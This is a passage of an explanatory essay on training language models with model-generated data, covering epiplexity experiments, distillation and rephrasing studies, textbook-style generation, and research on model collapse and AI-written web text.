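Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and update together at each step. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so a rule is a table of eight output digits, and there are 256 possible rules. A rule's number is its eight digits read as binary, so rule 15 is 00001111, rule 30 is 00011110 and rule 54 is 00110110. Rules 30 and 54 differ in only two digits.

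For each rule, the team started with a random row of 64 cells and ran it for 1,000 steps to get past the initial transient. They recorded the row, ran it for 48 more steps and recorded it again. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict the later row from the earlier one. They used networks of many widths and depths and estimated how much structure each rule's data contained.

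| | Rule 15 | Rule 30 | Rule 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls quickly, then levels off | Does not improve | Keeps falling slowly |
| Time-bounded entropy | Low | Highest | Medium |
| Epiplexity | Low | Low | High |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps just shift the row by 48 places. The networks learned this quickly and then had nothing more to learn. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks learned nothing from it. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. A network that recognises these patterns and learns what happens when they collide can predict part of the later row, and larger networks with more training predicted more of it.

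Generating the data took the same number of steps for all three rules, and the programs were almost identical. The compute spent on generating data therefore does not determine how much a model can learn from it. KataGo's self-play is a much larger example, since millions more games would have taught it little about ring-shaped groups.

The theory implies that developers who want interesting data should avoid transformations that a short, fast program can undo. This excludes rule 15, which is easy to reverse. But being hard to reverse is not enough. Researchers believe that rule 30 is hard to reverse, yet the networks learned nothing from its data.

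### What epiplexity leaves out

A dataset's epiplexity depends on the learner. In another experiment with rule 54, this time over 64 steps, some networks predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out every fourth row up to the final one. As compute rose, the direct networks did better and their estimated epiplexity grew. Beyond a certain compute budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly became the better choice, and the epiplexity of the data fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had enough compute to learn the eight-digit rule and apply it repeatedly, which takes only a short program. They expect such a drop to be rare for natural data, where more compute should usually reveal more structure.

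Epiplexity also depends on what the learner already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, points out that a deterministic simulator of financial crises can teach a model a lot if the model sees only the simulated histories. If the model also gets the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those histories can collapse. So computation "creates" information in this sense relative to a particular learner. This is still what a developer needs, since the developer is training a particular model with a particular compute budget.

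High epiplexity also doesn't mean that data is useful for a given task, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, although some of their results are encouraging. They wrote out chess games from Lichess in two ways, with the moves before the final board position or after it. Rearranging the text took almost no compute, and both versions contain the same information by Shannon's measure. The board follows routinely from the moves, but to predict the moves from the board, the model has to infer how the game went. The board-first version had higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples of each new task, the board-first model did about as well as the moves-first model on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

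*PRECOCIAL* (2026) independently tested epiplexity by measuring it in the output of computer programs, pretraining networks on each program's output and then fine-tuning them on Wikipedia text. Networks pretrained on higher-epiplexity data tended to predict the text better, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The final loss on the synthetic data had almost no correlation with perplexity (−0.08). But epiplexity was worse at ranking similar programs. In two of three automated searches for good programs, an earlier program had higher epiplexity than the final one, although the final one gave better results. The measure seems good enough to choose between broad kinds of data, but not to refine a generator.

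Other responses concern how learning takes place. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static quantity that measures how much structure is available in principle but leaves out the process of acquiring it. A particular training run may miss structure that the best program would use. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds a practical difficulty, that neither estimation method naturally gives a signal for each batch that takes little compute and could steer training directly. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) turns to scaling laws, which already describe a model's loss curve and so offer a way to estimate epiplexity when choosing between kinds of data.

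### Consequences, selection and facts

The strength of the objection depends on whether the model is supposed to work out the consequences of known rules, learn which of its outputs a checker accepts, or learn facts about the world that could have been otherwise.

In chess, the automata and mathematics, the rules already determine every answer, but the learner lacks the computation to reach it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post on the epiplexity paper, Suhas Kotha gives the example of all the theorems that Lean, a program for checking formal proofs, would accept. A short program can list them by trying every possible string of symbols, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. A learner with limited time cannot work that way and would do better to learn the recurring results and techniques, which makes for a much longer program. In such cases, compute can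 produce training data that teaches something new, even when the outside input is as small as a page of rules.

Selection is the case that Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, analyse. They extend the data processing inequality to include an external signal S, such as the verdicts of a checker. With M for the trained model and the other letters as before,

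I(M;W) ≤ I(X;W) + I(S;W|X)

The last term is the information about W that the verdicts add to what was already in the existing data X. If a model trains on its own outputs and nothing outside it influences which ones it keeps, this term is zero, so the model's information about W can only stay the same or fall. Random sampling produces varied attempts, and the verdicts determine which ones become training data.

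The signal also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues trained a judge to infer a set of requirements and assess whether answers met them, then repeatedly retrained it on its own judgments. With no external standard to correct it, the judge accepted fewer answers each time and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the answers had not changed.

According to a version of the same argument that circulates on online forums, a model learns nothing new from text it wrote itself, and new information enters only when something outside the model filters the text, such as human ratings or a test with a clear right answer. This is correct for unfiltered text. A model's own probabilities already fit its own samples better on average than any others could, so the average update from training on those samples is zero. Sampling error can still make the model worse over repeated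 rounds. The argument is also correct when the filter is human judgment. If people prefer one joke to another, their ratings contain information that the model could not have calculated from a set of rules.

It is a mistake to treat every useful filter as a source of new information in Shannon's sense. If the rules of Go are part of the data X, then the winner of each finished game follows from X, and I(S;W|X) is zero, yet AlphaGo Zero still improved. Besides filtering existing moves, its search calculated better move probabilities for the network to learn. Li and colleagues claim that synthetic data helps only when I(S;W|X) is positive, which holds for Go only if the rules count as something outside the data. Their inequality limits the information a model can have about W, but not how much of that information the model can use in the time available.

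Checkers contribute in two ways. A proof assistant or a game's scoring rule performs a calculation that the model had not done, or had done unreliably. A human rater, a laboratory experiment or an answer key based on measurements adds information that could not be calculated from the existing data. Both can improve a model, but a developer can get only the first with compute alone, once somebody has written the checker.

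The data processing inequality is a real limit for contingent facts. Suppose W is whether it rained in Paris yesterday and the model's data ends a month ago. If the climate records give a 30% chance of rain, about 0.88 bits of uncertainty remain. A better weather model might extract slightly more information from the old measurements, because most learners extract less than the inequality allows. But no amount of processing can exceed that limit, and generating a million weather reports for Paris would add no information about whether it rained. Finding out requires a new observation, such as a rain gauge reading.

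Finzi and colleagues suggest that if a large enough computer could simulate the processes behind natural data, synthetic data could in principle replace all of it. This is true of general patterns, but a simulation reproduces our history only if it starts from the actual state of the world. Their experiment with the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of moving air, shows the difference. Tiny errors in the starting state grow exponentially, and the team trained a language model to predict the state after they had grown by a factor of about e^30. Giving the model the approximate starting state barely improved its predictions, but it still learned the overall distribution of states, which is shaped like a butterfly.

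*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the mutual information between an agent's internal state and its particular environment, and epiplexity as a learner with limited compute would estimate it. A simulated dataset can have high epiplexity and still contain no information about which of many possible worlds is the real one.

Much of what people want from a language model requires both facts and working out what follows from them. To work out how long a pan of water takes to boil, a model needs the heat capacity of water, which somebody had to measure, and some arithmetic, which it can practise on problems it generates itself. If it has the heat capacity wrong, generating a thousand problems may improve its arithmetic, but they will all repeat the wrong number.

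## Language models trained on text that models wrote

Developers train language models on large amounts of model-generated text. Generating this text adds no new observations of the world, but training on it often helps in controlled experiments. "Synthetic data" here covers three operations, each with a different benefit.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. The student picks up part of what the teacher learned, so whoever trained the teacher has already spent most of the compute behind it. Rephrasing rewrites existing documents in another style or format. The documents supply the content, and the compute goes into rewording them. In generation from seeds, a model starts from a topic, a few concepts or a source document and writes a new textbook chapter, exercise or question, so much of the content has to come from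 the model.

In practice these operations overlap. A strong model that rewrites a web page may correct a mistake or add an explanation, and a model trained on the result is then learning partly from the strong model. This makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from the compute used for rewriting and how much from the human text the strong model was trained on.

### Getting more from a fixed body of text

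A developer short of text can use compute to generate more, but a simpler option is to train on the same text again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a scaling law for repeated text in 2023 and found that the benefit of further passes drops quickly after about four. In their law, an extra pass may add almost nothing but never does harm.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) at Stanford trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. After too many passes through the text, the models overfitted, meaning they learned its peculiarities and got worse at predicting new text. Making the models larger eventually had the same effect, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff and colleagues had acknowledged the problem and left out most of the overfitted runs when they fitted their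 scaling law.

Stronger regularisation solved much of this. The team used weight decay, the same kind of penalty as the third term in AlphaGo Zero's loss, and the largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With the stronger weight decay, loss fell steadily as the models grew, along a curve that levels off at 3.43. The best loss without it was 3.75.

The team reduced the loss further with ensembles. It trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and a different document order, and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models achieved a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One theoretical explanation is that many features of a text help predict it, and a single model tends to learn only some of them, while separately trained models learn different ones.

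Kim and colleagues expressed these gains as "data efficiency", which is how many times as much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. They estimated it at 2.29 for stronger regularisation and 5.17 for ensembles of large models. No real run can reach these figures, because the first assumes infinitely many parameters and the second also assumes infinitely many models. The best actual runs reached 2.09 with one model and 3.75 with an ensemble of five. These are still large gains from compute alone, since the only text used was the original 200 million tokens.

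The method also worked when the team continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while one model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The comparison somewhat favors the ensemble, because the 73-billion-token model used its developers' original settings. A smaller batch size alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

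### Distillation without a stronger teacher

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one, so Kim and colleagues used distillation to compress it:

1. They trained eight models of 300 million parameters on the 200 million tokens.
2. They let the ensemble write new text without a prompt.
3. They trained a new model of 300 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of the real and the generated text.

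The new model had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained on the real text. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

This is an unusually clear example of turning compute into training data, because the teacher and student both derive from the same 200 million tokens of human text. A single model of 300 million parameters also worked as the teacher, and a student of the same size and design outperformed it and roughly matched the 3.43 limit.

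That is consistent with the argument that a model gains nothing, on average, from training on its own unfiltered samples, because the student is a fresh model with new random parameters and also trains on the real text. According to the theory the team cites, this kind of self-distillation amounts to combining the teacher and the student into an ensemble of two. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the teacher had not extracted all the information in the 200 million tokens.

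Developers often pretrain small models by distilling much larger ones, which were trained on far more human text with far more compute. The small model's own training compute therefore understates the compute needed to produce it, and the size of its own dataset understates how much human text went into it.

### Rewriting web pages

Maini, Seto and colleagues introduced the best-known recipe for rephrasing, WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training), in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024). They prompted Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to paraphrase passages from C4, a noisy collection of web pages. They tried four styles: simple enough for a toddler, like Wikipedia, terse and abstruse, and as questions and answers. They limited each example to 300 tokens because the model tended to lose information when it rewrote longer ones. They then trained new models on equal parts of original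 and rephrased text, including the originals so that the models would also learn to cope with typos and messy formatting.

Adding paraphrases to the original text sped up pretraining about threefold. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 85 billion tokens of C4 and their paraphrases, averaged 49.4% on eight tests of general understanding. A model trained on all 170 billion tokens of C4 averaged 47.3%. Cruder ways of varying the text, such as swapping in synonyms or deleting words at random, did much worse than paraphrasing.

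On five tests of specialised knowledge, the WRAP model scored 45.5%, about the same as TinyLlama, a model of similar size trained on a dataset of a trillion real tokens. Maini and colleagues concluded that synthetic data "can not impart 'new knowledge'" and only makes learning faster. Their results on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, don't fit this conclusion well. A model trained only on paraphrases scored 44.0%, while the one trained on all of C4 scored 33.5%. They suggest that Mistral may have corrected misconceptions as it rewrote the pages. If so, the model trained on the paraphrases did gain some knowledge from Mistral.

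The threefold speed-up leaves out the compute used to write the paraphrases. Generating 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 GPU-hours. The paper's figure for one training run of the 1.3-billion-parameter model is about 6,000 GPU-hours, although the training speed it reports implies nearly 11,000. For a single small model, generating the paraphrases took more compute than training, but a developer can reuse them for other models.

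*RePro* (2025) gives its baseline model as much compute for pretraining as the model trained with rephrased text gets for rephrasing and pretraining combined. The baseline makes four passes over the best 28.8 billion tokens from a pool of 72 billion, processing 115.2 billion in total. The other model still does better in all five categories of task. This is good evidence that rephrasing can be worth the compute, though the total leaves out the rephrasing model's original training. The compute needed for rephrasing also depends heavily on the method. *RePro* reports rephrasing the same pool up to 87 times faster than another method, ReWire.

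### How much generated text to mix in

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, ran a much larger comparison at Meta. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens, using different mixtures of unfiltered web text and text written by Mistral-7B. The generated text was Wikipedia-style paraphrases, question-and-answer paraphrases, or new textbook chapters. They judged each mixture by its loss on 14 other kinds of English text, leaving out code and mathematics.

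| Training text | Compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases only | No faster |
| One-third paraphrases, two-thirds web text | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web text | Worse |

Generated text worked when added to human text but failed as a replacement for it. The best share of paraphrases was about 30%, a rough figure because the finer search covered 20% and 50% but nothing in between.

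The speed-up of 5 to 10 times probably overstates what a careful developer would gain. It covers training but not generating the data. It was also measured against unfiltered web pages, so some of it may come from removing junk, which a filter can do with much less compute. The baseline in *RePro* was harder to beat in this respect, because it kept only the best part of the pool.

It isn't clear why a mixture works so well. Kang and colleagues compared word frequencies to test one possible explanation, that paraphrases resemble the test material more closely than web pages do. Plain web text was the closest match, yet it did not give the best models.

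A stronger generator did not help much either. Paraphrases by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters were better training data than those by a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain, and its Wikipedia-style paraphrases were worse. If the benefit came mainly from the generator's knowledge, the largest model should have produced the best data. But the test used only one student, a billion-parameter model trained on 5 billion tokens, so it can't rule out a contribution from knowledge that only larger students would absorb. There is also some disagreement about how small a generator can be, since Maini and colleagues had found one with 1.8 billion parameters about as good as Mistral-7B.

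### Megadocs

A developer who runs out of documents can rephrase each of them many times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how much this helps. They again used 200 million tokens of web text, from 164,000 documents, and trained models of 300 million parameters with carefully tuned regularisation and repetition. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote up to 32 paraphrases of each document. Loss fell from 3.55 without paraphrases to 3.41 with 32, and by then it had nearly stopped falling.

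They convert losses into amounts of data with a law fitted in the earlier Stanford study,

L = 1.30/D^0.23 + 1.89

where D is the number of real tokens in billions. The paraphrases reduced the part of the loss above 1.89 from 1.66 to 1.52. The ratio of these numbers, raised to the power 1/0.23, is about 1.47, and the team's unrounded figure is 1.48. Training with the paraphrases was therefore worth as much as having 48% more web text.

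The usual method shuffles the paraphrases among all the other documents, so nothing links the 32 paraphrases of the same document. Kim and colleagues instead made each document into one long "megadoc", in two versions. In the first, stitching, they placed all the paraphrases one after another, followed by the original. In the second, latent thoughts, they cut the original into 33 pieces. At each of the 32 cuts, they inserted a passage of reasoning, written by Llama, that leads from the text before the cut to the text after it.

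With 32 generations per document, the results were as follows. The last two columns follow from the average lengths that the paper reports.

| Method | Data efficiency | Gain on benchmarks | Tokens generated | Generated tokens per real token saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled paraphrases | 1.48 | 5% | 3.7 billion | 39 |
| Stitched paraphrases | 1.64 | 6% | 3.7 billion | 29 |
| Latent thoughts | 1.80 | 9% | 2.2 billion | 14 |

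Generated text is thus a very poor substitute for human text, token for token. A developer with spare compute may still choose to use it, but generating it takes considerable compute. Writing 3.7 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Training the student on the shuffled paraphrases took less than half of that. The data-efficiency figures don't include the compute for either step.

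Stitching uses the same paraphrases and changes only their order. Putting the original last worked better than putting it first. The team relates this to epiplexity, since it is easier to turn a detailed document into a vaguer paraphrase than to go back, as with the chess games written with the board before the moves. Megadocs also delayed overfitting, so the models could train for five times as many steps. With the settings that were best for shuffled paraphrases, megadocs still helped, but their lead no longer grew with the number of generations. Much of their advantage at 32 generations therefore comes from extra training compute that would not have helped with shuffled paraphrases.

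The distilled ensemble from the earlier study is a useful comparison. Its loss was 3.36, against 3.57 for a model of the same size trained directly, and the formula above turns this into a data efficiency of about 1.8. That equals the best megadoc result, without any text from an outside model. (The two studies sampled their documents slightly differently, so the match is approximate.)

However, the two gains are distinct. Paraphrases and megadocs lowered the estimated limit for ensembles of 300-million-parameter models by at least 0.12, while self-distillation left it almost unchanged. Either the rewritten texts bring out structure that these models cannot learn from the originals, or they contain information that the Llama model learned from other text.

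### Whose knowledge is in the paraphrases

Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give several reasons to think that their gains are more than distillation. They trained larger students, with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that generated text helped these more than the small ones. They reason that if the benefit came only from the gap between generator and student, it should shrink as the student improves. This is not conclusive, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens is still far weaker than Llama and may just be better than the small students at learning from Llama's text.

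The result also conflicts with the Meta study, where the advantage of generated text tended to shrink as models grew. This is probably because the Meta models in that test trained on up to 50 billion tokens of web text, while the Stanford models trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. A larger model overfits repeated text sooner, so it benefits more from new wordings.

An experiment by Suhas Kotha and colleagues, described in the megadocs paper, is better evidence because the same model was both generator and student, with no stronger teacher. They used articles totalling 1.3 million tokens, with questions that test comprehension. Training Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly on the articles raised its accuracy by at most 3.5%. Training it on 840 million tokens of its own paraphrases, about 650 for each original token, raised it by 16.6%. The facts came from the articles, but the model learned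 them far more reliably from the paraphrases than from repetition.

Even here, human text did more than supply the articles, because a model can rewrite its own data only after training on a large amount of it. Llama could paraphrase the articles because it had already trained on a huge amount of other text. A one-billion-parameter version did not paraphrase well enough to be useful. The 300-million-parameter models in the Stanford study could not reliably follow an instruction to rephrase, so the team had to use another model as the generator.

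Rephrasing has nevertheless become common. Kim and colleagues list Olmo 3 and Kimi K2, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among recent models whose developers used generated text to improve or extend their training data.

### Textbooks written from seeds

Microsoft's phi team, whose first model was phi-1 in 2023, argued for writing new documents to train on. They reasoned that web pages are mostly diffuse and badly explained, so a small model should learn more from text that resembles a good textbook. They prompted GPT-3.5, a much larger model, to write such text, and the resulting small models matched larger ones on some tasks.

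In their own version of the method, Kang and colleagues sampled keywords from web pages to vary the topics, turned the keywords into outlines, and prompted Mistral-7B to write chapters for different audiences. They asked for definitions, explanations, worked examples and, where it made sense, code. A chapter averaged about 450 tokens and often ended with exercises.

The human contribution to a model-written textbook chapter is a few keywords, the prompt, and everything the generator learned in pretraining. Unlike a paraphrase, the chapter has no source document to keep it accurate, so it is limited by the generator's knowledge. This is why the phi team needed a large generator. The phi-4 report, published in 2024, argues that synthetic text is especially good for reasoning once adding more web text brings little improvement, but it also acknowledges that the approach can weaken a model's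 factual knowledge and make it more likely to invent facts.

Maini and colleagues also point out that someone has to choose the topics, and a team that chooses topics close to the tests will get good scores whether or not textbook prose is better to learn from. They complain that the phi team disclosed little about how it generated its data, which makes it hard to tell whether its scores come from the topics or the prose.

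The Meta study shows that textbook chapters written by a modest generator cannot replace web text as training data. Kang and colleagues compare the textbook results to model collapse, the degradation that can follow from training on generated text. The study doesn't test the phi models' main claim, even though its results look bad for the phi approach. Its generator was much smaller than GPT-3.5, and it measured loss on ordinary prose, leaving out code and mathematics, where textbook-style text should help most.

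### Questions from half a million web pages

SynthLLM combines seeds with source documents. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) used SynthLLM to produce 7.4 million mathematics problems with answers.

The team first needed web pages about mathematics. A language model wrote sample documents from course syllabi, and the team trained a classifier to tell these from random pages in FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web text. GPT-4o then rated a selection of pages from 1 to 10 for relevance, clarity and language, and the team trained a better classifier on the ratings. Two rounds of this left about 520,000 documents.

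Next, Mistral Large wrote questions in three ways. The simplest was to copy any questions already on a page and add similar ones, which gave many duplicates. The second was to list the topics and concepts on the page, pick some at random and write an exercise that combined them. The third combined concepts from different pages. For this, the team built a graph of about 32,000 topics and 200,000 concepts, linking any two that occurred on the same page. A random walk through the graph picked a handful of concepts, favouring links between those that often occurred together. The program then found the two pages that shared the most concepts with this handful, and Mistral Large wrote questions based on both. Finally, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a mathematics model, answered all the questions.

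Recombining concepts let the team get much more useful training data from a small set of pages. In one test, they generated up to 150 questions from each of 2,000 documents, and scores were still rising at 150. Two simpler methods, which paraphrased existing questions or rewrote them for different imagined people, had stopped improving scores by then.

Qin and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes on growing shares of the data. This was fine-tuning, further training of models that had already been through pretraining, so they added a term to the usual law:

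error = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

D is the number of synthetic tokens, and D_l stands for what the model had already learned about mathematics. For the two larger models, curves fitted to smaller datasets correctly predicted the results with the full 4.5 billion tokens. The 3-billion-parameter model then solved 60.0% of the problems in MATH, a standard benchmark, and the 8-billion-parameter model solved 71.3%.

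The paper's best-known claims extrapolate far beyond these runs. It predicts that gains diminish after about 300 billion tokens, more than 60 times the largest dataset the team used. It also predicts that the larger model would approach its ceiling at 1 trillion tokens and the smaller one at 4 trillion, nearly 900 times that dataset. At 4 trillion tokens, the smaller model is projected to overtake the larger one, scoring 84.4% against 83.2%. There is no obvious reason for this, which suggests that the curves are unreliable so far out. The experiments support steady improvement up to 4.5 billion tokens but give little evidence of where it ends.

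They also don't show how much of the improvement came from the questions and how much from the answers. A 72-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics wrote the answers, so the smaller models were learning from a much stronger teacher throughout. Qin and colleagues did not check whether the answers were right. They left that for later work, which they expected would improve the data but require more compute.

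## Model collapse and the role of filtering

In most of the experiments above, a model wrote the training text once and the developers mixed it with human text. If each new model instead trains on the previous model's output, errors build up. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. It is the main way that turning compute into training data can ruin the data, and a normal distribution is enough to show how it works.

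### Refitting a normal distribution

Suppose a developer has n measurements, such as people's heights, from a normal distribution with variance σ². The developer fits a normal distribution to them as the "model", draws n new values from it, throws the old ones away, and repeats the process with the new values.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. Values always lie closer, on this measure, to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate tends to come out slightly too small. After t rounds, the expected variance is

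(1 − 1/n)^t · σ²

With n = 100, each round removes 1% on average, and about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But the variance still shrinks towards zero in almost every individual run, because the random errors multiply. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall, for example, leaves 99% of the original. By a standard approximation, the median run after 100 rounds has about 36% of its variance left with the corrected estimate and only 13% with the maximum-likelihood one. A few runs with unusually high variance pull the averages up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) and *Context Collapse* (2026) both argue for judging collapse by individual runs rather than averages. That seems right, since a developer has only one sequence of models.

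Rare cases are affected most. When 37% of the variance remains, the standard deviation is about 60% of its original value. If we ignore any drift in the mean, the share of values more than one original standard deviation from it falls from 32% to 10%, and the share more than three away falls from about 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

The same happens with categories, such as words or topics. A category with probability q is missing from n independent samples with probability (1 − q)^n. In 100 samples, a category with a 10% probability is almost never missing, but one with a 1% probability is missing 37% of the time. Once a category is missing, a model that copies the observed frequencies will never produce it again.

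Larger samples slow the collapse. With a million values per round, the expected variance after 100 rounds is still 99.99% of the original. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) likewise found that forgetting takes a long time in simple distributions with many samples. But larger samples do not protect the rarest cases. An item expected to appear once in a dataset has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, however large the dataset is.

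### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought model collapse to wide attention in *Nature* with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, when a model loses the rare cases, from late collapse, when its output bears little resemblance to the original data. They attribute collapse to sampling error, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and training procedures that fail to find the best fit.

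Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned the model on the real text, cut that text into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next generation on the resulting synthetic dataset, which was as large as the original. They continued to generation nine and repeated the experiment five times.

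Fine-tuning on real text cut the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 115 to 34. Later generations that saw no original data lost 20 to 28 points of this gain. The loss was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, but these models trained for ten passes instead of five, so the retained data may not explain the whole difference. The generated text increasingly consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

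Sampling error was probably not the only cause. The team generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing at random. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that this over-represents common text even when the model is perfect. The team did rule out small models' tendency to repeat themselves as an explanation, since penalising repetition made the later generations worse.

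The most important assumption is that each generation's output completely replaces the data before it. Both the paper's mathematical results and the version of the experiment with the large losses assume this. In practice, the existing web data remains available after a model is trained on it.

### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when models keep training on the old data as synthetic data is added. They trained language models with 9 million to 126 million parameters on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new dataset of the same size, and the team trained a new model from scratch, either on the new stories alone or on the new stories and all the earlier data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so "real" data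 here means the original dataset rather than human writing.

The team also studied linear regression, where the error can be calculated exactly. The table gives the smallest language model's loss, which was 1.82 in the first round, and the regression error as a multiple of its first-round value.

| Training data in round n | Language model loss, round 4 | Regression error, round 10 | Regression error, round 100 |
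|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data, original size | 2.39 | 10 | 100 |
| Latest synthetic data, n times the original size | 2.18 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All data so far, including the original | 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Replacement adds a full dose of new noise to the regression in every round, so the error grows in proportion to n. With accumulation, the data added in round i makes up only 1/i of the total. Its noise affects the fitted line with a weight of 1/i, and the squared error with a weight of 1/i². The error is therefore

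1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first-round error. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many rounds follow.

Accumulation prevents the error from growing without limit, but in the regression the error can still be up to 64% higher than with the original data alone. The language models did improve, with loss falling from 1.82 to 1.74. However, they also trained for longer as the dataset grew, and one of the paper's control experiments suggests that this explains the gain. In that experiment, the first model trained on a fifth of TinyStories and had a loss of 2.56. Adding three rounds of synthetic stories reduced the loss to 2.28, but training on the original stories three times reduced it further, to 1.99.

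Accumulation didn't fully protect rare features either. In an experiment with a model that generates pictures of faces, the error kept rising, though much more slowly than with replacement. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories largely disappeared.

### What counts as collapse

Whether models collapse depends partly on how researchers define collapse. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, vanishing variance and the loss of rare cases. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising.

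The same confusion explains much of the apparent conflict with *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), which argues that collapse persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. The paper compares each mixture with an equal amount of purely real data and counts the shortfall in performance as collapse. By that standard, the regression above collapses too, since its error settles at 1.645 instead of 1.

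Some of the disagreement is about substance. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, but only under standard statistical assumptions. Without those assumptions, it shows that collapse can happen arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. It finds that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if that other model depends only on stable sources. This fits the distillation results above, where one fixed teacher wrote the text and no training loop followed.

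Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic rise in error is unlikely, because developers keep old data, add new data and filter it better over time. Two members of the team had also worked on the accumulation experiments, but the point about replacement holds regardless. In a simple model of categories, they calculate that total collapse, where only one category is left, takes a number of rounds proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy. For web-scale data, that would mean trillions of rounds. This estimate is less reassuring than their conclusion, because rare categories start to vanish in the first round, as the earlier calculation shows.

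They accept that models will lose some rare data and say nobody knows how much or how quickly. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that low-resource languages and marginalised communities may suffer earlier and more severely because the data often covers them thinly. An average error over all text could hide this almost completely.

### Model output on the web

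Developers who scrape the web now collect a good deal of synthetic text whether they want it or not. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that 23% to 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the increase is accelerating.

Other figures differ widely. Constantin (2026), in *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship*, reports a share of about 10% for all the pages Pew Research Center sampled. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives 35% for pages in the July 2026 crawl with a publication date after the release of ChatGPT. Only 10% to 15% of pages have such a date, so the 35% figure may not hold for new pages in general. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* also corrects statistically for errors by the detection software, while Pew counts every page above a fixed score.

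Some evidence suggests that AI-generated web text is less varied than human writing. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform and weirdly cheerful*, a study of websites up to May 2025 found that AI-generated texts were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written ones. The study found no significant increase in false claims, but its fact-checkers covered only about 250 websites.

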